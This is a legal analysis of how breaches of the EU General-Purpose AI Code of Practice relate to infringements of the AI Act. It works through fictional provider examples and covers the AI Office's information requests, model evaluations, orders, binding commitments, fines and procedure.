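Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that meets the Code's criteria for a safe reference. The second covers a company that searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. Such a company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This developer has broken the Code because its model is too advanced for the first exception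 and the developer never looked for evaluators, as the second requires.

The relevant provision, Article 55(1)(a), requires providers to evaluate the model but does not specify who must do the work. Recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, so both sides could cite it. The legislators clearly considered outside testers but did not make them compulsory in every case.

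The Commission would therefore have to prove that the evaluation itself was inadequate. It might find that the company's staff had too little time or computing power, or that they tested only a version with all its safeguards switched on. It might find that outside researchers soon discovered a dangerous capability the company should have detected. The absence of external evaluators makes such failings more likely and harder for the company to rule out, but it does not prove them.

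To show alternative adequate means, the developer would have to explain how its own testing provided the expertise and freedom from commercial pressure to release that external testers bring. It might show that its testers were equally qualified, reported to the board instead of to product managers, and kept records complete enough for others to repeat their work. A recital in the chapter supports this approach by recognising alternative means that produce "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. The Commission has also said in its guidelines that external evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first, so it can hardly treat their involvement as a guarantee of quality.

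A developer that signed the Code but tested its model only internally, when the Code required outside evaluators, has broken the Code. It has still complied with the Act if its tests were sound. If the tests missed a serious risk because they were poorly designed, the developer has probably infringed Article 55, and its decision not to use outside evaluators would help the Commission show negligence.

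### Example 3: a missing complaints contact

A fictional company signs the Copyright chapter and sells an image generator built on its own model. It has a written copyright policy, its web crawlers obey robots.txt, and it filters out images that closely copy its training data. But it never sets up the contact point or complaints procedure that Measure 1.5 requires. A photographers' association suspects the company of ignoring opt-outs but cannot find anywhere to send its complaint.

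The relevant obligation is in Article 53(1)(c), which requires a copyright policy and addresses opt-outs but does not mention complaints. Measure 1.5 also covers complaints that a signatory has not kept its commitments under the Copyright chapter, so its main purpose is to help outsiders hold signatories to the Code.

To prove an infringement, the Commission would have to argue that a copyright policy without a complaints channel is not a real policy. That argument would be most plausible if the missing channel had caused a failure that Article 53 does cover. Rights holders can opt out in ways other than robots.txt, and a crawler might miss some of those opt-outs. If the company had no other way of learning of them, the lack of a complaints channel would be evidence that its policy did not "identify and comply with" them.

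The company might answer that photographers can write to its legal department, or that it regularly checks its training data against a register of opt-outs. It would not need to prove that these arrangements are as convenient as the Code's procedure. Article 53(4) requires it to demonstrate compliance with the obligation, and it does not need an equivalent for every measure if it meets the obligation without one. On these facts, the company has broken its commitment but has probably not infringed the Act. A rights holder's claim for copyright infringement would be a separate matter.

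### Does keeping every commitment prove compliance?

Keeping every commitment does not prove compliance either. All three chapters of the Code open by stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. Conclusive evidence settles a question so that nobody may contradict it. Under this clause, adherence is still ordinary evidence, which the Commission can rebut. Crowell & Moring doubt the Code's legal certainty because of this clause.

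A signatory that keeps every commitment could still infringe the Act in several ways, partly because the Code is narrower than the Act in places. Commitment 6, on security, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is available free. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption. A company could rely on the exemption, leave its model and servers poorly protected, and still comply with Commitment 6. If intruders then altered the model and harmed its users, the existence of a better free model would be a weak defence under Article 55.

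Other commitments depend on the company's own judgement. Under Commitment 4, signatories set their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but must justify them. A company could apply its criteria consistently and still release a dangerous model because the criteria were too lax. The Commission might accept that the company followed the required steps but still find that it had not adequately mitigated the risk.

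The Copyright chapter also warns that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Signatories remain responsible for checking that the measures in their copyright policy comply with national copyright rules. A court could therefore find that a signatory infringed copyright even though it followed the chapter. That finding would not by itself show that the company lacked the policy required by Article 53, though it might reveal flaws in the policy.

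Even so, a signatory that has kept all its commitments is in a strong position. The Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, and its guidelines call adherence "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". To fine such a company, the Commission would have to identify something that the Code does not cover or that the company judged badly, and then show that the company was at least negligent in relying on a text the Commission itself had recommended.

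### Do some measures exceed the Act?

Meta refused to sign the Code partly because it believed the Code went well beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the Code adds any obligations, and *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) repeats that position.

Meta and the Commission can both be right. Meta was complaining about what a company must do if it signs, and a signatory does have to do some things that a provider could lawfully leave undone. These include the complaints procedure and Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, which requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and offer rights holders automatic notice of changes. The Commission is describing what the law requires, and a voluntary code cannot add to that.

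The Act suggests that a code may go further than the Act's own obligations. Article 56(2) requires the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Extra measures are therefore not a defect in a code, but it is also hard to argue that the Act already requires everything in the Code.

The adequacy assessment does not settle the question in the Commission's favour either, because it checks whether the code leaves out anything the Act requires. A code could pass while containing measures that go beyond the Act.

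The Commission's denial also makes it hard for the Commission to win a case by showing only that a provider broke a measure. If the measure is in the Safety and Security chapter, the Commission can often point to a matching legal obligation too, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is so broad, but it probably can't if the provider merely lacks a contact for complaints.

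## How does the AI Office learn of a breach, and what can it order?

The AI Office depends on providers for much of what it knows about their models, and signatories tell it more than other providers do. If it suspects a breach, it can question the provider, test the model and, as a last resort, order the provider to take the model off the EU market. A broken commitment can start this process, but any resulting order must be based on the AI Act.

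Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in their own countries, can only ask the Commission to use those powers.

### What signatories report

Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter send the AI Office their risk-management framework and a report on each model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they submit these through EU SEND, a secure file-transfer platform that is also used for the notifications and incident reports the Act requires and for non-signatories' compliance reports.

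The AI Office could learn from a model report that the developer in Example 2 released a far more capable model without any outside evaluation. The report describes how the company assessed the model's risks, so an official who read it carefully should notice that only the company's own staff tested the model. A non-signatory has not promised to send such a report before release, so the AI Office might learn of the same omission much later.

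The list of documents includes nothing equivalent for the Copyright and Transparency chapters. The image company in Example 3 could go years without a complaints contact and never have to disclose this in a routine submission. The AI Office would find out only if it asked or someone else told it.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

Downstream providers can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) if they believe a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. The complainant fills in and signs a form in any official EU language, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and gives reasons for the complaint, preferably with documents. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but the complainant can't stay anonymous,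 which may deter a small company from complaining about the supplier its product depends on.

Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of model providers can use a separate whistleblower tool, which the Commission launched in late November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can remain anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected them against retaliation, a change announced in *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025). Protection is less certain for an employee who reports only a broken commitment, because the directive covers reports of breaches of EU law. However, the directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, and an employee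 could argue that skipping a safety measure in the Code does so.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under Article 90, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members must agree, which means 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board.

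None of these channels is specifically for breaches of the Code. A downstream company still waiting for documentation 20 days after requesting it should therefore base its complaint on Article 53(1)(b), the duty to inform downstream providers, and cite the Code's 14-day limit as evidence that the supplier is too slow.

### Dialogue and requests for information

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the AI Office's formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The AI Office has held these dialogues since 2025 and said that it would, if anything, intensify them after August 2026.

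The Act provides for a more formal "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may open before it requests information, access to a model, or measures. The provider has no right to a dialogue, but it should usually welcome one, because it can offer binding commitments only in a dialogue held before the AI Office requests measures.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when it needs information for its work.

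The Commission can use this power to ask whether a developer is following the Code. It could ask the developer in Example 2 for its test results, its testers' qualifications and its reasons for not appointing outside evaluators. The Commission could fine the developer for a false answer, even if a truthful one would have revealed only a breach of the Code.

### Testing the model

If the documents are not enough to determine whether a provider has complied, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert, without the Commission first having to show that the provider's information was inadequate. It lets the Commission request access through an API, the interface by which one program uses another, or through "further appropriate technical means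 and tools, including source code".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how far this access can go. It may include:

- the model's weights, another name for its parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

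The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a time limit. It can set minimum technical requirements, so a provider can't obstruct the tests by offering a connection too slow to use. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

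Article 92 itself mentions source code but not weights, so a provider reluctant to share its weights might argue that an implementing regulation can't add to the Act. This argument looks weak, because the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include weights when the tests require them. The provider would do better to argue that a particular test could work without the weights, because the regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

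The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. When assessing their independence, it must consider any contracts they had in at least the previous 12 months with the provider concerned or any other provider. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. This matters because *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as thin, and many of them are likely to have worked with AI companies. The provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto.

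The AI Office has no general power to inspect a provider's offices or interview its staff. The law firm Orrick (2024) contrasts this with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws on online platforms and large technology companies, which give the Commission these powers directly. The AI Act grants them only when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority. In Example 2, officials could therefore run their own biological and cyberattack tests, but they could not make the original testers explain why nobody looked for outside evaluators.

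### Orders to comply, mitigate or withdraw

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider. The word is milder than its effect, because failing to comply is a ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission may request where "necessary and appropriate":

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
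- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

An order to comply suits the incomplete documentation in Example 1. Annex XI requires the missing facts, so the Commission can order the company to add them. It can't order the image company in Example 3 to set up a complaints contact merely because the company promised one.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. (It does include Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.) The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The Commission therefore has no express power to order a provider to comply with Article 55, even though most of the Code's commitments relate to that article.

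The power to require mitigation fills part of this gap. If its tests showed that the model in Example 2 could help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission could require stronger safeguards. But it would have to evaluate the model first, and the concern would have to be serious. Mitigation orders also don't suit a company that reports its incidents late, since the problem may be its paperwork rather than its model.

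Article 93 sets no separate condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, it lets the Commission order a recall more easily than it lets the Commission order a company to report incidents on time. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall over a late report would be very hard to defend. The Commission would probably tell the company to improve its reporting and warn it of a fine, which Article 101 allows for an infringement of Article 55.

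The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting a system back from users or disabling it. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, either could mean cutting off access in the EU. Every product built on the model would then stop working unless its maker found a replacement. If people have already downloaded the model's parameters, the provider has no practical way to get them back. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

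### Binding commitments

A provider of a model with systemic risk can try to settle a case before the Commission orders anything. Under Article 93(3), it may offer, during a structured dialogue, to implement measures that reduce a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can then make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer in Example 2 might promise to let outside experts test the model within three months and to limit its use in biology until they finish.

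Once the Commission accepted that offer, the company would have made two promises of outside testing with quite different legal effects.

| | Commitment in the Code | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, for all signatories | The provider, for its own case |
| How it takes effect | The provider signs the Code | The Commission adopts a decision |
| What it can cover | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | Measures against a systemic risk at EU level |
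| How it can end | The provider may withdraw its signature at any time | The provider cannot end it alone |
| What a breach means | Possible evidence of an infringement | Breach of a Commission decision; the Commission can reopen a closed case |

The Commission can't make a company's commitments binding in every dispute. If a company accused of having an inadequate copyright policy promises to improve it, the Commission may be satisfied and drop the matter, but it can't make the promise binding by decision under Article 93(3).

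The Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed if the provider breaks a binding commitment, under Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation. It can also do so if the measures prove ineffective, if it closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This list is not exhaustive. Settling a case is therefore less final than the phrase "no further grounds for action" suggests.

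It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93". The provider could reply that it offered the measure itself and that the Commission requested nothing. The implementing regulation gives the Commission some support by referring to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on binding commitments. But the same sentence mentions broken commitments separately, and an implementing regulation can't create a new ground for fines.

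EU competition law, which Christoph sees as a close model for Article 93(3), leaves no such doubt, because Regulation 1/2003 expressly lists breach of a binding commitment as a ground for fines. In 2009 the Commission made binding a promise by Microsoft to offer Windows users in the EU a choice of web browsers. Microsoft then left the choice screen out of an update to Windows 7 between May 2011 and July 2012, and about 15 million users did not see it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, but the Commission fined it €561 million in March 2013. The Commission did not have to prove that favouring Microsoft's own browser had broken competition law.

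The legislators could have copied that ground into the AI Act but did not, which gives a provider a reasonable defence. The Commission can avoid the problem in two ways. After an evaluation that raises serious concern, it can request the same mitigation measures under Article 93(1) and fine the provider if it still refuses. It can also reopen the case and prove an infringement of Article 55, for which the broken promise would be useful evidence.

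### Urgent cases

The Commission can use its powers in Articles 91 to 93 without first opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market, under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation. Interim measures require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. They also require a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation.

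A broken commitment alone would not meet this test, because the finding must concern the Act. An apparent infringement of Article 55 would meet it, so the Commission could use interim measures in the cases where it cannot order compliance under Article 93. For example, if a security researcher showed that intruders could easily steal a very dangerous model, the Commission could act at once and finish its investigation later.

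A provider might challenge the legal basis of such an order. The Act's articles on supervising model providers do not mention interim measures, and the Commission adopted the implementing regulation under provisions on evaluations and on the procedure for fines. The Commission could argue that interim measures are part of that procedure, but a power to set procedural rules does not obviously extend to keeping a model off the market. The Commission would be safer relying on Article 93(1)(c), which already allows it to restrict a model's availability.

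### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests later that week to the news site Euractiv, whose *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes them as the first use of the new powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission publicly confirmed that number on 1 September but did not name the companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

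The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company can be fined for giving a false or misleading answer to a "simple request", but not for ignoring it. The AI Act allows a fine in either case, so a provider that ignored the letter because of its title could be fined.

All recipients faced questions about the general obligations, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional ones about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives the details. On copyright, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU rules, including the duty to publish a summary of training content. It asked a smaller group of leading developers how they:

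- prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models;
- protect their physical infrastructure;
- give outside evaluators access, and follow up their safety recommendations;
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

Article 55 does not expressly mention outside evaluators or monitoring after release, but the Code covers both. The AI Office seems to be using the Code as a checklist for questions about the Act, so a company that has skipped one of the Code's measures should expect the AI Office to ask about it.

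Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with "its three chapters another way". This slightly overstates the requirement, since non-signatories have to comply with the Act but not with the Code's chapters. If the AI Office does expect this, it is treating the Code as a minimum standard for everyone.

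The requests are weaker evidence of how the AI Office treats signatories. Virkkunen said the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. This fits the promise that signatories will face fewer requests, but a company can have a close dialogue without signing, and nobody has published the list of recipients. Signing does not give immunity from requests, since by October Virkkunen had said that the AI Office had also sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

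### How much can the AI Office check?

Checking 30 companies' answers is harder than sending them questions. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission to warn that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

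In addition to drawing on the scientific panel, the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on matters including model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As well as supervising models, the Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

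The Next Web reports that in the months before August 2026 the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had signed the Code, so signing evidently did not guarantee quick access. The AI Office can now back requests for access with the threat of a fine, but it still needs people who can design the tests and interpret the results.

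With so few staff, the AI Office will probably have to trust much of what signatories report. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected to this in a November 2026 open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also called on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

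## How does a broken commitment affect a fine?

A signatory that breaks a commitment risks a fine only if it has also committed one of the violations listed in Article 101(1) of the AI Act. The Commission must consider the signatory's commitments when it sets the amount, and under its guidelines it may reduce the fine for those the signatory carried out. A broken commitment brings little or no reduction, and it may help the Commission show that the signatory knew what the Act required.

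### The maximum fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For example, a provider with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 5% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

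Below that point, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half of that. Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, applies the lower of its two limits to small and medium-sized companies. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small model developer has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

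It is also unclear whose turnover counts when a provider belongs to a larger group. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 case on the GDPR, the Court of Justice based the maximum fine on the turnover of the whole economic unit, including parent companies. However, a recital in the GDPR refers to competition law's concept of an undertaking, but Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only the provider.

The Act has no formula for setting a fine below the maximum. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and any commitments. Article 100, on fines for the EU's own institutions, lists more factors in the text from Osborne Clarke, including cooperation with the regulator, earlier infringements, and whether the institution reported the infringement itself. A model provider can argue that these factors are relevant to proportionality,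 but commitments are the only factor in Article 101 that directly concerns the provider's own efforts to comply.

### Do commitments lower a fine?

Under the English text of Article 101(1), the European Commission "shall also into account" commitments made under Article 93(3) or in codes of practice. The missing verb is evidently "take". Paragraph 96 of the Commission's 2025 guidelines covers the same point in noticeably different terms.

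| | Article 101(1) | Guidelines, paragraph 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Commission have to consider commitments? | Yes ("shall") | It "may" |
| Which commitments count? | Those "made" in a relevant code | Those "implemented in line with" a code assessed as adequate |
| What is the effect on the fine? | Not specified | Possibly a reduction ("mitigating factor") |

The guidelines cannot make a duty in the Act optional. If a signatory raises its commitments in its defence, the Commission must at least address them, and a court could fault a decision that ignored them.

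A company that signed the Code and then did nothing might argue that signing alone deserves some reduction in its fine. It made its commitments on the day it signed, and legislators could have written "kept" instead of "made" if they had wanted to reward only performance.

But the Commission can take a commitment into account without reducing the fine. The same sentence covers binding commitments under Article 93(3), and it would be absurd to reduce a company's fine for making a binding commitment that it then broke. Article 101(3) also requires fines to be dissuasive. They would deter less if a company could reduce any future fine just by signing the code, which it can do by emailing a form to the AI Office.

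The harder cases involve companies that kept only some of their commitments. A company that kept all the relevant ones will usually have complied with the Act, so it will seldom need a reduction. The guidelines say only that credit depends on "the specific circumstances". A sensible test would be whether the commitment the company kept is related to the infringement. If the internal tests in Example 2 missed a serious risk, the developer could ask for credit for its other safety measures, but hardly for its copyright policy.

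### Can a broken commitment raise a fine?

Article 101(1) does not rule out a higher fine, since "take into account" could mean raising or lowering it. The best argument for raising it is that signatories benefit from lighter supervision. A company that received lighter supervision because of a promise it did not keep has arguably behaved worse than one that never signed.

The arguments against a separate increase are stronger. Such an increase would in effect punish the breach of the Code itself, and making signatories pay more for the same infringement would discourage companies from signing. The guidelines also mention commitments only as a mitigating factor, and EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them.

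A broken commitment can still raise a fine indirectly, if it shows that the infringement was deliberate and therefore more serious. Suppose three companies of the same size each report a death linked to their models after 30 days, and the Commission finds that each has infringed Article 55:

- One never signed the Code, so it has no commitments for the Commission to consider.
- Another signed and set up a reporting system, which failed on this occasion. It has a good case for a reduction.
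- The last signed but never set up a system, despite reminders from its own staff. It should get no reduction, and the reminders suggest that it acted intentionally.

The last company might pay more than the non-signatory, but because of its intention and not because it had signed.

### Intention and negligence

The Act does not define "intentionally or negligently", the standard of fault in Article 101, but the Court of Justice interpreted the same requirement under the GDPR in *Deutsche Wohnen* and another judgment on the same day. According to PwC's *ECJ*, a company is at fault under those judgments if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the law, whether or not it actually knew. The management need not have committed the infringement itself, because the conduct of anyone acting on the company's behalf is enough, as Pingen (2024) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative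 Fines*.

The Court has not yet applied this test to the AI Act but probably would, because the wording is so similar. If it did, the company in Example 1 could not escape a fine by showing that its directors did not know about the blank entries in its documentation.

The Code is public, so non-signatories can't easily claim ignorance of it either. But a signature also shows that someone with authority accepted the Code's measures as a way of meeting the Act's obligations.

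A signatory can reply that it knew about a measure but did not believe the Act required it. This reply is most plausible for measures that go beyond the Act, such as the complaints contact in Example 3, but breaching those measures probably does not infringe the Act anyway. The reply is weaker where a measure spells out an open-ended obligation. If the company could not have been unaware that a 30-day delay was too long under Article 55, sincerely believing otherwise would not help it.

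A company can knowingly break the Code without intentionally infringing the Act. For example, a manager who skips outside evaluation to meet a launch date has deliberately broken a commitment. But if the manager honestly thought the internal tests were good enough, the company may have been only negligent about Article 55. The Commission can fine the company whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, but the distinction should affect the amount.

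### False answers and false reports

Giving a misleading answer to a formal request for information is "finable on its own", says Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The provider must have been at least negligent, so it cannot be fined for an unavoidable mistake.

The maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for any other ground in Article 101, which is unusually strict. In competition law, the maximum for misleading information is 1% of turnover, compared with 10% for the infringement itself. Article 99 of the AI Act also sets a lower maximum for misleading the authorities about an AI system. Under Article 101, the fictional provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a false answer.

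It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for a false statement in a report that the provider submits only because it signed the Code. Article 101(1)(b) covers providers that failed to comply with a request under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". On their own, the last words could cover any information given to the Commission. Article 99 supports this broad reading because its equivalent rule covers information supplied "in reply to a request", and Article 101 omits those words.

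The narrower reading is still more convincing. The words about misleading information appear in the same point as those about formal requests. Article 91 requires each request to warn the provider about fines for false answers, while a voluntary report involves no such warning. Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly when the wording is unclear.

Suppose the developer in Example 2 falsely writes in its model report that outside experts tested the model. That statement alone probably does not justify a fine under Article 101(1)(b). But the AI Office can send a formal request for the experts' names and results. If the developer invents them, the Commission can fine it for the false answer. The original report would then help show that the false answer was intentional.

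Article 55 of the AI Act requires incident reports whether or not the provider has signed the Code, so a provider that deliberately leaves the most serious facts out of one may infringe that article directly.

### The procedure before a fine

Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, the Commission first opens proceedings. If it intends to impose a fine, it then sends the provider its preliminary findings.

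The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Before the deadline expires, it can ask for more time, but it must give reasons. The Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the case. It does not have to consider a late reply.

The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes do not count towards this limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A signatory that wants credit for its commitments should therefore make its case in the main text and put its test results and internal policies in the annexes. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading, although the implementing regulation has no separate fine for breaking this rule.

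After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not tell their client what the documents contain. The engineers who built a model may therefore be unable to read all the evidence about it. Neither the provider nor these experts can see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel, even if an alert from the panel led to the case.

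The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases. It also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, the Commission must let that provider give its views before closing the case. The regulation sets a five-year limitation period for fines.

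### Industry criticism of the draft rules

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April. CMS noted in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that the draft combined broad powers of access with "tightly structured defence rights". In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for substantial changes. A comparison of the final text with the draft described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) shows that the Commission made only some of them.

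| Issue | Draft | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Exceptions for well-reasoned requests | 50 pages, with no exception |
| Time to object to the disclosure of confidential information | One week | Extensions for large or complex files | One week |
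| Interim measures | Allowed | Removal, or at least a right to be heard | Allowed, with no express right to be heard |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence | Still possible, but without the words "at any time" |
| Independent experts | No formal way to object | A way to object on objective grounds | Providers may submit reasoned observations |

The extra week to reply is the clearest gain for providers accused of an infringement. The listed reasons for reopening a case are only examples, so removing "at any time" changes less than it might seem to.

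CCIA Europe's strongest legal argument was that the AI Act allows interim measures only for AI systems. The Commission kept the provision anyway, so a provider that loses access to the EU market under an interim order may ask the Court of Justice to decide whether the Act allows such an order.

Unlike those who wanted weaker powers, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks) welcomed the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, saying it provided "much-needed legal certainty".

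### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider can challenge a fine before the EU courts, starting with the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101(5) gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can replace the Commission's figure with its own, even a higher one, which makes an appeal somewhat risky.

The Court's power to set the amount of a fine itself could matter to a signatory that received no credit for its commitments. In competition cases, the Commission's guidelines on fines do not bind the Court when it uses this power. If the same applies here, the Court could give more weight than the Commission did to commitments that a provider only partly carried out, or it could decide that the Commission had been too generous.

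### Has the Commission fined anyone yet?

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine under Article 101. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. After opening proceedings, the Commission would still have to send its preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine on either company before 2027 is very unlikely.

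## Which breaches are excused by the first-year arrangement and the 2027 deadline?

The first-year arrangement matters mainly for breaches that ended before 2 August 2026, for which the Commission very probably cannot impose a fine. It does not excuse a breach that is still going on. The 2027 deadline gives stronger protection, but only for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Until that deadline, a signatory can break a commitment about one of those models without infringing the AI Act. The Commission can still ask questions about the model and act against it if it is dangerous.

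### Duties without enforcement

Between 2 August 2025 and 1 August 2026, Articles 53 and 55 bound the providers of new models, but the Commission could not enforce them because Article 113 sets a separate starting date for each part of the Act. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but Article 101, on fines, did not. Articles 91 to 93, on requests for information, evaluations and orders, belong to a chapter that applied only from August 2026.

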